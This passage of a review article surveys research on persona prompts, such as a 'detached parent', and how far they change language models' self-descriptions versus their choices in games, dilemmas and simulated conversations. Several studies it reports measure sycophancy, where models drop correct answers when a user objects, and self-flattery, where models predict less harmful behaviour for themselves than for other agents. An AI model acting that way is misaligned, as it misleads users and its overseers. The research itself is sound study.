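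In the direct method, the model reads a short persona, such as "A retired intelligence officer", and gives every rule a weight from 0 to 100. In the other method, it answers a personality inventory in character, rating the truth of statements like "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." A fixed key, which the model never sees, converts the answers into weights.

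Licato and colleagues chose 50 very different personas and had another model rate how strategic each sounded. With GPT-4o setting the weights, these ratings correlated with playing strength at 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs of the inventory method, but at only 0.08 and 0.05 in two runs of the direct method. The contrast was similar with Mistral Small and less clear with Llama 3. With Llama 4, one direct run also gave a significant correlation (0.35). The researchers conclude that simply telling a model to act like a persona may change how it writes without changing its decisions much.

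Their own results suggest that conclusion is too strong. The ranking of the 50 players was more stable between runs under the direct method (a correlation of 0.52) than under the inventory (0.28). The directly prompted personas must therefore have played differently from one another, though not in a way that matched how strategic they sounded. Winning is also an indirect measure of fidelity, because a model that plays a reckless character faithfully might lose. In one GPT-4o run, the five best players under the inventory included a geopolitical strategist and the retired intelligence officer, but also a person afraid of throwing things away. Licato and colleagues claim only that the results look plausible.

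If the inventory helps, it may be because it replaces one broad judgement with many narrow ones. The statements are already about contested regions and spreading influence, and the researchers worked out in advance, with help from GPT-4, which rules each answer should affect. The model still had to answer coherently. GPT-4o usually separated opposite rules, such as attacking the strongest player and attacking the weakest, more clearly with the inventory, but the other three models mostly did so better with the direct method.

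*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) left the model to translate traits into actions entirely by itself. Before each decision, the model answered three questions: what its personality traits were, which of them the situation involved, and how it should act to be consistent with them. The paper compared how models described themselves in a questionnaire with what they chose in short scenarios, such as dividing points or naming a price. Answering the questions first narrowed the gap between the two for 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. In a more detailed test on seven models, leaving out any one of the questions removed at least two thirds of the benefit.

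This supports the idea that models benefit from an explicit step between trait and action. But just reminding the model of its persona produced about four fifths of the average improvement that the three questions did, and worked better than the questions for three of the seven models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder just before the model acts. The questions were more dependable, though, because they helped all seven models, while the reminder made one worse.

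### Which parts of a longer description matter

A prompt-writer could also supply a much fuller description. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, wrote profiles of about 600 words for 211 characters, using 28 headings, from age and education to goals and behaviour in conflicts. Five models played the characters in interviews and in scenes with several characters, and GPT-4o scored both. It scored the interviews from 1 to 5, and average scores for the scenes ran from about 20 to 45.

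Scores differed little between famous and newly invented characters, or between profiles written as structured lists and as continuous prose. Immoral characters, however, scored clearly lower than moral ones, by 0.20 to 0.35 points in the interviews and 6 to 9 points in the scenes. When the researchers had a model rewrite moral characters as immoral ones, scores in the scenes fell by about 20 points, whereas rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised scores by only 2 to 3. The size of the fall suggests that the rewriting may also have made the characters worse to play in ways unrelated to their morality.

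Scores held up fairly well when the immoral content was in a character's personality traits, and fell most when it was in the character's goals and moral principles. This does not refute Ye and Gao's suspicion that models do not handle trait words well, because Jun and colleagues scored the whole performance and did not check whether each trait was visible in it. Their result leaves open how accurately the models showed either the traits or the goals.

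Training seems to cause part of the difficulty with immoral characters. Jun and colleagues compared the open model OLMo 3.1 before and after training on which answers people prefer. Its score for faithfulness to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7, while its score for immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. A parent who doesn't care how a child is doing might well count as immoral on their scale. If so, "does not care about the child" could be hard for a model to act out even though its meaning is obvious, and a prompt-writer might do better to describe what the parent does.

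### "Remain detached" as a list of acts

The acts that Buss and Craik collected offer a starting point, once they are adapted to a typed conversation at home. A rewritten instruction might read:

- When your child tells you something, acknowledge it and ask nothing further.
- Do not mention your child's feelings or your own.
- Do not praise, comfort or show anger.
- When your child wants help or company, say you are busy, or say "later" without giving a time.
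- If your child is ill, hungry or in danger, do what is necessary and then go back to what you were doing.

The list has no rule about reply length because the original prompt asks for limited communication separately. It also has no rule about discipline, since a parent can be both detached and strict. Designers of simulated patients write similar rules to turn traits into behaviour.

Under these rules, "Oh. Okay." is still a good answer to the failed maths test. The offer of help breaks the fourth rule, and the hostile reply breaks the third. "That's fine, don't worry about it," which was the hardest reply to judge, now fails because it comforts the child. Two raters could probably agree more easily on whether a reply contains a question or a word of comfort than on whether it is detached.

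The rules work less well in situations their author did not foresee. If the child asks, "Do you even like me?", any direct answer would mention feelings. Someone who understood the character could say, "What kind of question is that? Eat your dinner." A model with only the rules might break one or return to the assistant's default warmth.

A list also narrows the character. Aloof acts barely correlate with one another, so there must be many kinds of detached parent, and these five rules describe only one. That parent may soon become monotonous, saying "later" to every request. The rules also forbid the occasional lapses that the word "generally" allowed in the original prompt. A writer could add "usually" to each rule, but the model would then have to decide when to make an exception, which is the kind of judgement the list was meant to avoid.

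The five rules also omit the reason for the behaviour. An exhausted parent, a depressed parent and a parent who has never much liked children could all follow them. Buss and Craik wouldn't consider this a loss, because they don't think traits explain behaviour. It matters more to a novelist or a trainer of family therapists, who may need the parent to respond believably when somebody asks what is wrong.

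The rewriting also changes what an experiment can test. Here the prompt-writer has decided what detachment means in a conversation between parent and child, much as Licato and colleagues decided which rules each answer in their inventory would affect. A model that follows the list shows that it can avoid questions and comfort when told to, but the experiment doesn't test whether it could work out that behavior from the word "detached".

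## Describing a trait and acting on it

A model told only that its character is "detached" can respond in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can describe the character as detached, for example by rating the statement "I comfort my child when things go wrong" as "very inaccurate". It can make the character sound detached by writing short, flat sentences. It can also make a detached choice, such as refusing to help the child with fractions. A parent who says "Fine. Which question?" and then works through the whole exercise sounds detached but behaves helpfully. There is good evidence that persona prompts change what models claim about themselves, and some evidence that they change how models write. The evidence about choices is harder to interpret.

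### Setting a trait by degrees

The most thorough study of models' self-descriptions is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). Its peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers tested 18 models and tried to set each Big Five trait at nine levels. Their prompts combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". For extraversion, low-end adjectives included "silent" and "unenergetic", and high-end ones included "talkative" and "energetic".

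The model then rated 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party", on a five-point scale. Each statement came in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers repeated the questionnaire with 50 short biographies at every level of every trait, which gave 675,000 answers per model. They left out six models whose answers had been too erratic in an earlier round, all of which had only been pre-trained. For 11 of the remaining 12, the intended level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, where 1 would mean the scores rose in exactly the intended order.

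The other traits mostly stayed the same. In one model, for example, the typical openness score remained near the middle of the scale while the researchers varied the other four traits. Smaller models did worse and often failed to clearly separate the lowest level of a trait from the highest.

This control is impressive, but the task is close to paraphrase. A model described in its prompt as extremely silent needs only ordinary vocabulary to reject "I am the life of the party", and it doesn't have to be silent. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that reliable answers about agreeableness may not reflect a tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

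They also had four of the models write social media posts at each level, and rated the posts with software that estimates Big Five scores from text. They judged the results excellent for all four. This test goes beyond a questionnaire, but it still measures wording, and a person can write sociable posts while turning down every invitation. Two members of the team later worked on *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025), which described the effect of such shaping on models' behaviour as still little known.

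### Cooperating and defecting

Games measure choice more directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but players who meet repeatedly can do well by cooperating. Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, had already used a language model to turn short personality descriptions into strategies for this game.

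In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026), Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play ten-round games against five simple programs. One program always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperated until its opponent defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

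The researchers first gave each model a Big Five questionnaire and then put the model's own scores into its prompt. Adding the scores made all three models more cooperative, although the scores only summarized the models' own answers. The researchers then set one trait at a time to the lowest score, 1, or the highest, 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the programs. Changing the other traits had much smaller effects.

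A persona prompt can change a model's choices completely, even when it consists of only five trait names and five numbers. It is less certain that the model portrayed a disagreeable player well. A player who defects in all ten rounds against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 14, while one who always cooperates gets 30. Always defecting might make sense for a spiteful character, but not for one who is merely selfish and wants the most points.

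GPT-5 was more selective when the prompt included its own scores. It cooperated almost all the time with programs that returned cooperation, and hardly more than before with the one that always defected. Sakai and colleagues conclude that personality prompts bias a model's choices without determining them. They also argue that the models weren't just matching the word "agreeable" to the word "cooperate", because the models adjusted to their opponents. That argument holds for the GPT-5 result but not for the games with agreeableness at 1, where neither of the newer models adjusted at all.

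The game also suits this trait unusually well, because "cooperative" is one of the adjectives that Serapio-García and colleagues used to describe high agreeableness. Getting from the trait to the choice therefore takes very little inference. The same choice can also come from different traits. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) used activation steering, which alters a model's internal numerical states instead of its instructions. One steered model cooperated out of kindness, and another because of norms and rules.

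### The Personality Illusion

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested claims and choices in the same models, using tasks that are further removed from the wording of the traits. The paper was accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers 12 chat models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four kinds of behaviour:

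- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model matches words such as "good" and "bad" to names associated with different social groups.
- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then reviews the answer and states its confidence again. The researchers compare the first figure with the model's accuracy and with the second figure.
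- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion in front of it. The score depends on whether the model switches to the user's side.

The researchers first compared the models' ordinary questionnaire answers with their behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model, at 82%, was the only one clearly above chance. But much of the variation within each model came from random settings and three standard system prompts, so there may have been little difference in personality to measure.

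The persona experiment avoids this problem because the researchers introduced the difference themselves. They gave the models an agreeable persona, worded in three ways taken from earlier research, and compared the results with those from the default prompts. Their measure, β, is how strongly a score predicts whether the persona was present. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a one-standard-deviation rise in the score multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by about fifty. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, so the same rise changes the odds by about 3%. A second persona, high in self-regulation, raised the matching questionnaire score but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

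These figures are hard to compare directly. A small rise in self-reported agreeableness could give a high β if it happened nearly every time, so 3.95 doesn't mean that the persona changed self-reports over a hundred times as much as behaviour. The result for sycophancy also depended on the wording of the persona, with β ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three versions and a statistically significant effect in at least one. The conference summary of *The Personality Illusion* is more cautious than the word "illusion" implies, and describes a "much weaker effect" on a model's behaviour than on its self-reports.

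### Whether sycophancy is a fair test of agreeableness

Han and colleagues chose sycophancy because, in the research on people that they cite, agreeable people are more inclined to go along with others. Giving way to keep the peace is also one ordinary meaning of "agreeable". But an agreeable person can also hold a moral view and be pleasant about it. Suppose a user thinks it right to sacrifice one person to save five, and the model replies, "I can see why you'd say that, and it's a horrible choice, but I still couldn't do it." Most readers would call this reply agreeable, but the test would count it as showing no sycophancy because the model didn't change its answer.

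Another difficulty is that the persona pushed the models toward traits they already tended to report. Han and colleagues compared six pre-trained models with the same models after training as assistants. The trained versions scored higher on self-reported openness (β = 1.48) and agreeableness (β = 0.74), and lower on neuroticism (β = −1.20). The comparison is rough, since Serapio-García and colleagues had found that models without this training answer questionnaires very erratically. Still, it fits the results of Sakai and colleagues, in which three OpenAI models scored about 4.25 out of 5 on self-rated agreeableness, compared with an average of 3.66 for people.

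An agreeable persona may therefore have had little room to change the model's behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, lowering agreeableness to 1 had a far greater effect than raising it to 5. Han and colleagues did not test a disagreeable persona, which might have clearly reduced sycophancy. That test would have been more useful to someone prompting a model to play a detached parent, because detachment also goes against the assistant's default behavior.

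The researchers picked sycophancy and risk-taking for the persona experiment because these tasks had shown the most counterintuitive patterns in the earlier comparison. That is reasonable if the aim is to see whether a persona can repair a weak link, but it makes the two tasks a poor sample of behaviour in general. Sycophancy is a fair test of whether "agreeable" makes a model more compliant, but testing whether the model acts agreeably would require many different acts, as Buss and Craik argued about traits in people.

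### Kindness against obedience

In *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024), kindness and compliance had opposite effects on obedience. The researchers adapted Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, in which an experimenter ordered participants to punish a "learner's" mistakes with what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The model continued a story about "The Teacher", whose personality was described in adjectives at the start. After each step, the researchers used another prompt to check whether the Teacher had stopped. They ran the story 50 times for each personality.

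Earlier research found that more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, presumably because it was harder for them to defy the experimenter. In the models, more agreeable Teachers stopped at lower shock levels. GPT-4o's least agreeable Teacher stopped at level 33.9 on average, its Teacher without a personality at 29.4, and its most agreeable Teacher at 5.5, before the learner showed serious distress. The pattern was weaker in DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Conscientiousness made no significant difference in any of the models, although more conscientious people also tend to give stronger shocks.

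Zakazov and colleagues observe that agreeableness seemed to act as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the Teacher was. They count this as a failure to match people, and it is a failure for anyone using models to predict the results of psychological experiments. But a novelist who asked for an extremely agreeable teacher would probably be satisfied. Many readers would expect a kind person to stop early, and Milgram's experiment became famous partly because so many ordinary people did not. The model was also describing a character in the third person instead of facing an insistent experimenter, so its answer may reflect how people imagine kindness more than how kind people behave under pressure.

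The same team also used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Seven models played the second player, with agreeableness or openness set at each of nine levels. Research on people links both traits to accepting unfair offers. Raising agreeableness did make the models accept more offers, but raising openness made them accept fewer, in every model tested.

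Higher settings did not always produce more of the behaviour, either. Zakazov and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each level of a trait, controlling for the size of the offer. Every model except GPT-4 had at least one step where a higher level moved acceptance in the wrong direction. All the models had followed the intended personality when answering a questionnaire, so a designer who checked a character only that way would have missed both problems.

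The result for openness may be weaker evidence about the models than it seems. The human evidence comes from one doctoral dissertation, and the usual meanings of "curious" and "creative" don't imply that a person will accept two dollars out of ten. A human actor given the same description might also have guessed wrong.

### Disputes between people and between models

A bargaining game leaves out most of what happens in an argument. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, studied a longer exchange, a dispute between a buyer and a seller over the sale of a basketball jersey. The two can negotiate a settlement involving a refund, the removal of negative reviews and apologies, or they can walk away. The researchers used 248 conversations between people who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. They also ran 1,000 disputes between copies of GPT-4o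 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash, giving them personalities drawn from the same distribution as the people's.

No trait significantly predicted how well a person did in the final settlement, but in all three models, higher agreeableness led to a worse settlement. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one, but neuroticism had no such effect in any of the models. More agreeable versions of GPT-4o mini and Claude were less likely to answer a calm remark with a threat or a demand for their rights.

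Here the persona affected the models' choices more than the corresponding trait affected people's. This is almost the reverse of the finding in *The Personality Illusion*. The study's design may explain some of the difference between models and people. Kwon and colleagues made apologies more important to agreeable models, following a pattern in the human data, and the final score depended on each side's priorities. With only 248 human conversations, they could also have missed a modest effect of agreeableness in people.

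The experiments with agreeable personas suggest that models readily change their behaviour when an act is part of what the word means, such as cooperating, giving ground in a dispute or refusing to hurt someone. They seem to do badly when psychologists had to discover the link between trait and act, as with agreeable people's obedience in Milgram's experiment. If this also applies to detachment, a model given a detached persona should readily stop asking about a child's feelings. It would be much less reliable on less obvious consequences, such as how a detached parent would divide money between two children. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested detachment.

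### Broad traits and specific intentions

In June 2026, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, including much of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, raised a different objection to that paper's method in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20, so it would be odd to demand more of a model. They therefore turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to this theory, people's behaviour follows from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they feel they have.

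Questionnaires based on the theory are about a particular act in particular circumstances. A Big Five question might be whether someone is cautious, while the corresponding question for this card game is whether they intend "to flip cards carefully". In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the same four kinds of task as before. The new questions described a policy for the task, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains, and asked what the model thought of it and intended to do. The model then did the task in the same conversation, without being told to be consistent. For risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, close to the human figure.

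In the social bias task, by contrast, models made more stereotyped associations when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Including this task lowers the average correlation to 0.25. The correlation also varied widely between models. It was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Under the same conditions, the Big Five questions had correlations of no more than 0.07 with risk-taking, honesty or sycophancy. Their weak correlation with behavior in people therefore explains only part of the original result, since even 0.20 would have been much higher. Comparisons with people need some care, though, because a correlation of 0.20 in people comes from comparing different individuals, while these figures come from comparing repeated runs of one model under different policies and settings.

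### What happened in separate conversations

A questionnaire can influence the behaviour it is supposed to predict. If a model has just answered that it intends to respect the user's opinion, that answer is still in the conversation when the user disagrees. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table gives the correlations between questionnaire and behaviour, using the attitude questions for honesty and the intention questions for the other tasks. Its last column shows how similarly a model behaved in the two arrangements.

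| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models' stated intentions were still fairly similar in the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, but their responses to the dilemma and the user's opinion were not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been shaping those responses until it was removed. Social bias hardly changed, apparently because training had fixed those associations too firmly for a few questions to alter them. Honesty, measured by how well the models judged their own confidence, was somewhere in between.

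Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. For the largest Qwen model, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent but did little to bring those reports closer to their behavior. The researchers tried 30 character descriptions, which gave the model the same character in both conversations, and self-reports became steadier in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. (A later section covers the stability of self-reports over long conversations.) But the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models that had lacked a clear link gained one. Sycophancy still depended on what was in the current conversation.

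Another, simpler reason may be that many of the descriptions, which varied in occupation, background and personality, probably had nothing to do with the task. Being told that a character is a retired beekeeper gives a model little guidance on whether to abandon its view of a moral dilemma. Intention and behaviour might have matched better if the persona had described someone as easily swayed. The experiment tested whether having a character makes models do what they say they will do, not whether they act out the character's traits.

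The questionnaire's influence is a flaw for a researcher who wants to predict behaviour, and Kocielnik and colleagues recommend giving the questionnaire in a separate conversation. A prompt-writer could use that influence by having the model state, before the child speaks, what this parent intends to do if the child asks for help. The statement would still be in the conversation when the request came. The reminder that Yang and colleagues placed just before each decision may have worked in a similar way. Either method might become less effective as the conversation grows longer.

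### Whose behaviour the model describes

If a model's description of itself predicts its behaviour so unevenly, the description may not be based on any self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), using nine sets of behavioural tests on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models answered as themselves, without personas.

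In one test, the model answered exam questions on many subjects, and the researchers counted how often it gave up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict this rate for each subject. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Across all nine sets of tests, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24.

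Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When models could see the exact test questions, these answers predicted a model's own behaviour at 0.28, at least as well as its answers about itself. The average of what other models said about themselves was a better predictor, at 0.35. Newer and larger models showed no clear improvement, though the data could not rule out a small one. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

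The study is limited evidence about personas because models had to predict rates across many situations, which is harder than saying whether they are kind. Most people would struggle to say how often they give way in arguments about chemistry compared with law. But the study plausibly explains the questionnaire results. If a model describes itself by drawing on what it has learned about AI assistants, then when playing a detached parent it probably draws on what it has learned about detached parents.

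Knowing what a trait word means is useful in a performance. If a model playing the uninvolved parent agrees with "I comfort my child when things go wrong", it has probably misunderstood the part, and a few questions would be enough to reveal this. If it disagrees, it seems to know roughly what "uninvolved" means, though whether it can use that knowledge to control its behaviour is a question for a later section. To check the behaviour, the prompt-writer would still have to run the scene in which the child fails the maths test and read the model's reply.

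## Detachment: emotional distance without hostility

The prompt-writer has to know what "detached" means before judging that reply, and the word has at least four established senses. In parenting research, it means low responsiveness to the child, which is roughly the sense in Ye and Gao's prompt. A parent who is detached in this sense may be lively and affectionate with everyone else.

Detachment as a psychiatric trait applies to relationships with people in general. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, describes it as a tendency to keep both social distance (avoiding company, having few friends) and emotional distance (being reserved and aloof). The DSM-5 version also covers a reduced capacity for pleasure, and its component traits include depressivity and suspiciousness. The DSM-5 would therefore give some support to a model that played a clinically detached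 parent as gloomy or wary, but not to one that played the parent as angry, because it lists hostility under other traits.

Attachment theory, which concerns how people behave in close relationships, has a concept narrower than detachment, called avoidance. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (Zhou, Guan and Zhang, 2026) defines it as discomfort with intimacy, dependence and emotional disclosure. An avoidant person may be good company at work and pull away only when a partner wants comfort. Avoidant people have a "fearful" style if they also worry about rejection and a "dismissing" style if they don't.

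"Detached" can also be praise. A good surgeon or judge pays close attention and does what the job requires, but keeps personal feelings out of it. This is nearly the opposite of the uninvolved parent's detachment, because the surgeon and the judge still pay attention and help. A chat model has to change its usual behavior very little to show this kind of detachment.

### Neighbouring qualities

Several other qualities resemble detachment in a short exchange. The replies in this table are invented.

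| Quality | What it consists of | Reply to "I failed my maths test" |
|---|---|---|
| Detachment | Little interest in the other person and little feeling towards them | "Oh. Okay." |
| Hostility | Ill will | "What did you expect? You're lazy." |
| Calm | Little agitation | "That's all right. Sit down and we'll see what went wrong." |
| Formality | Impersonal, correct wording | "Thank you for informing me. I shall arrange a tutor." |
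| Sadness | Low mood | "Oh, love. I can't seem to do anything right for you." |
| Brevity | Few words | "Oh no! Hug?" |

The calm, formal and brief parents are all involved, since each offers help or affection. The hostile parent is involved too, because their anger shows that the result matters to them. Sadness is the hardest to separate from detachment, because a depressed parent might also say "Oh. Okay.", and a reader would need more of the conversation to tell the difference.

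A detached reply can also be long: "Right. There's pasta on the stove, and I've got a call at seven that'll probably run over, so keep the television down." None of it is about the test. (The next section deals with short replies.)

### Why detachment might be hard to act

"Detached" should plausibly be among the hardest descriptions for a chat model to act out. Detachment is mostly the absence of behaviors that training has made habitual for chat models, such as comforting, asking follow-up questions and taking an interest. Language models are also bad at leaving something out when told to.

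Detachment is partly an absence of behavior, but people also show it through specific acts. Buss and Craik's students listed dozens of aloof acts, and fiction writers often use such acts. A chat model can write a passable cold father in a short story, where the narrator can describe him turning a page of his newspaper while his child is talking. When the model plays the father in a chat, it can show his detachment only through his words, unless it adds stage directions.

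Words can still convey some of this distance. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, reword a worried remark to a partner who wants to quit a job and study for the civil service exam. Without a persona, the model ended the remark with "Can you honestly promise you'll pass it on the first try?" With a dismissing persona, it replaced this appeal for reassurance with a flat statement: "No one can guarantee a first-time pass."

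The claim about habit, including the trained agreeableness described earlier, has better support. Zhou and colleagues gave 32 chat models a standard attachment questionnaire with 18 statements about anxiety and 18 about avoidance. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times, rating how well each statement described it on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted an average above 4 as high. By this measure, 26 models were "secure" (low on both), six were "preoccupied" (anxious but not avoidant), and none was dismissing or fearful. Two of the secure models were borderline, with scores of 4.0 for anxiety. No model came close to the cutoff for avoidance, where the highest score was 3.4.

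These are self-reports, and the models were under instructions never to mention being an AI, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would treat anyone. They do suggest that every one of these models describes itself differently than usual when prompted to play a dismissing character.

### Instructions that begin "do not"

The remaining claim, that models can't leave things out on request, is too broad. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, only about a quarter to a third of the descriptions avoided them. When the prompt listed them, Gemma 3 4B avoided them and their derivatives in 91% of descriptions. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 97%, or 72% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.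 The researchers suspect that such instructions make models overcautious, so that they say too little, though saying little would suit the role of a detached parent.

Prohibitions work less well when the forbidden thing is also the obvious thing to say. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability *P* that the model would give the expected word, then added an instruction not to use it. The chance that the model used the word anyway was roughly

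p = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × *P*))

This comes to about 5% for a word the model would hardly ever have chosen and 45% for one it was certain to choose. Prohibiting a word by name can also make it more likely, as happened in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes.

If the same holds for whole behaviours, the instruction "do not comfort the child" should fail most often when the child most obviously needs comforting. The failure rate for a model playing a parent would probably be lower than 45%, because Rana's model had to give a one-word answer without using the only correct word, while a parent who mustn't offer comfort can still say "Oh. Okay." Comfort also takes many forms, so a model can follow the instruction literally and still be kind.

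Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that over long conversations, rules about what to leave out lapsed while rules about what to include held, in three of the four models studied most closely. This is a reason to include rules about what a detached character does. Of the rules suggested earlier, "say you are busy" may well outlast "do not praise, comfort or show anger".

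### The accuser and the rationalizer

*Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions* (Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues, 2025) used human raters to compare two simulated patients, one hostile and one detached, built on GPT-4 to help train doctors. Their communication styles came from the family therapist Virginia Satir, who described five ways people communicate under stress. The appeaser gives way, the accuser attacks, the rationalizer retreats into detached logic, the distractor jumps between subjects, and the congruent person speaks openly. The accuser was Gerhard Anton, a bus driver with chronic pain. The rationalizer was Andreas Petersen, a car industry manager who had depression and burnout but suspected a vitamin B12 deficiency.

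The prompts gave much more detail than the word "detached". The model received a summary of the role and then an "author's note", a case record with 45 headings, including mood, topics to avoid and communicativeness. The software kept inserting this note six messages before the doctor's latest one, so that it stayed near the end of the conversation. Each patient also had a scripted opening line, with private thoughts that only the model could see. Both patients resisted any talk of psychological causes until the doctor acknowledged their feelings and explained the connection.

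Early versions kept up their style for only four to six prompts before drifting towards a neutral tone. The researchers solved this by adding detail about the patient's mood and situation. They also tried stage directions with the accuser, but dropped them because the model kept repeating a "quiet sigh" and had him slam his hand on the table. Showing a character's mood the way fiction does evidently takes some care in a chat.

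The raters were mostly psychotherapy professionals at a 2024 congress on psychosomatic medicine. Fourteen talked to the accuser and 15 to the rationalizer, exchanging about 15 messages on average. They rated the accuser's authenticity at 3.8 out of 5 and the rationalizer's at 3.7. They then chose which of Satir's five styles they had met, with "none of the above" as an option. Three chose that option for the accuser and one for the rationalizer. Among those who chose a style, most recognised the rationalizer. Bodonhelyi and colleagues say only that a "notable portion" recognised the accuser, whom raters most often mistook for a congruent patient or a rationalizer.

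A few raters mistook the rationalizer for a distractor. The researchers think this was because he kept steering away from psychological causes, much as a distractor avoids the issue. The mistake is understandable, because changing the subject is one of the few ways to show distance in words, and people also do it for other reasons.

The raters also chose adjectives for each patient from a list based on Satir's descriptions. The table shows which style the chosen adjectives belonged to.

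| Adjectives belonging to | Accuser | Rationalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuser | 56.4% | 41.5% |
| Rationalizer | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| Distractor | 12.8% | 7.6% |
| Appeaser | 10.3% | 9.4% |

The raters described the detached patient in hostile terms as often as in detached ones. Software that estimates emotions from text similarly ranked annoyance as his most common emotion and calmness fifteenth. Raters also often called both patients "overstimulated", which is unexpected for someone detached. Bodonhelyi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training from human feedback had taught it to stay responsive and engaged.

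Some of this hostility probably comes from Petersen's case record, which described him as quick to become irritated under stress and ready to threaten to seek help elsewhere. Any patient who repeatedly rejects a doctor's explanation will also seem somewhat hostile. With so few raters and only one detached character, the study can't separate the effect of the detached style from the effect of this particular patient.

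The rationalizer does show that a model can keep up a detached, logical manner for a whole conversation when the prompt describes it in detail. (A later section covers experiments that vary emotional and rational styles systematically.) But he is easier to play than the uninvolved parent, because he is distant from his own feelings rather than from the person he is talking to. He also has medical reports and lab results to discuss, and he explains things at length, which chat models do anyway.

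### Turning the warmth down

Commercial assistants now have settings for low warmth. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in December 2025, with a choice of more, less or the default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, says that "less" makes the tone more neutral but keeps "the same response length and completeness". In its example of a request for job interview tips, the warmer answer begins "You've got this", while the less warm one goes straight to researching the company and practising answers. A reviewer who tried the settings over a weekend found that they took effect at once and could make ChatGPT sound like someone from the HR department, as reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*.

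A less warm ChatGPT would be professionally distant, but it wouldn't act like an uninvolved parent. If told about the maths test, it would presumably leave out the sympathy and explain how to prepare for the next one.

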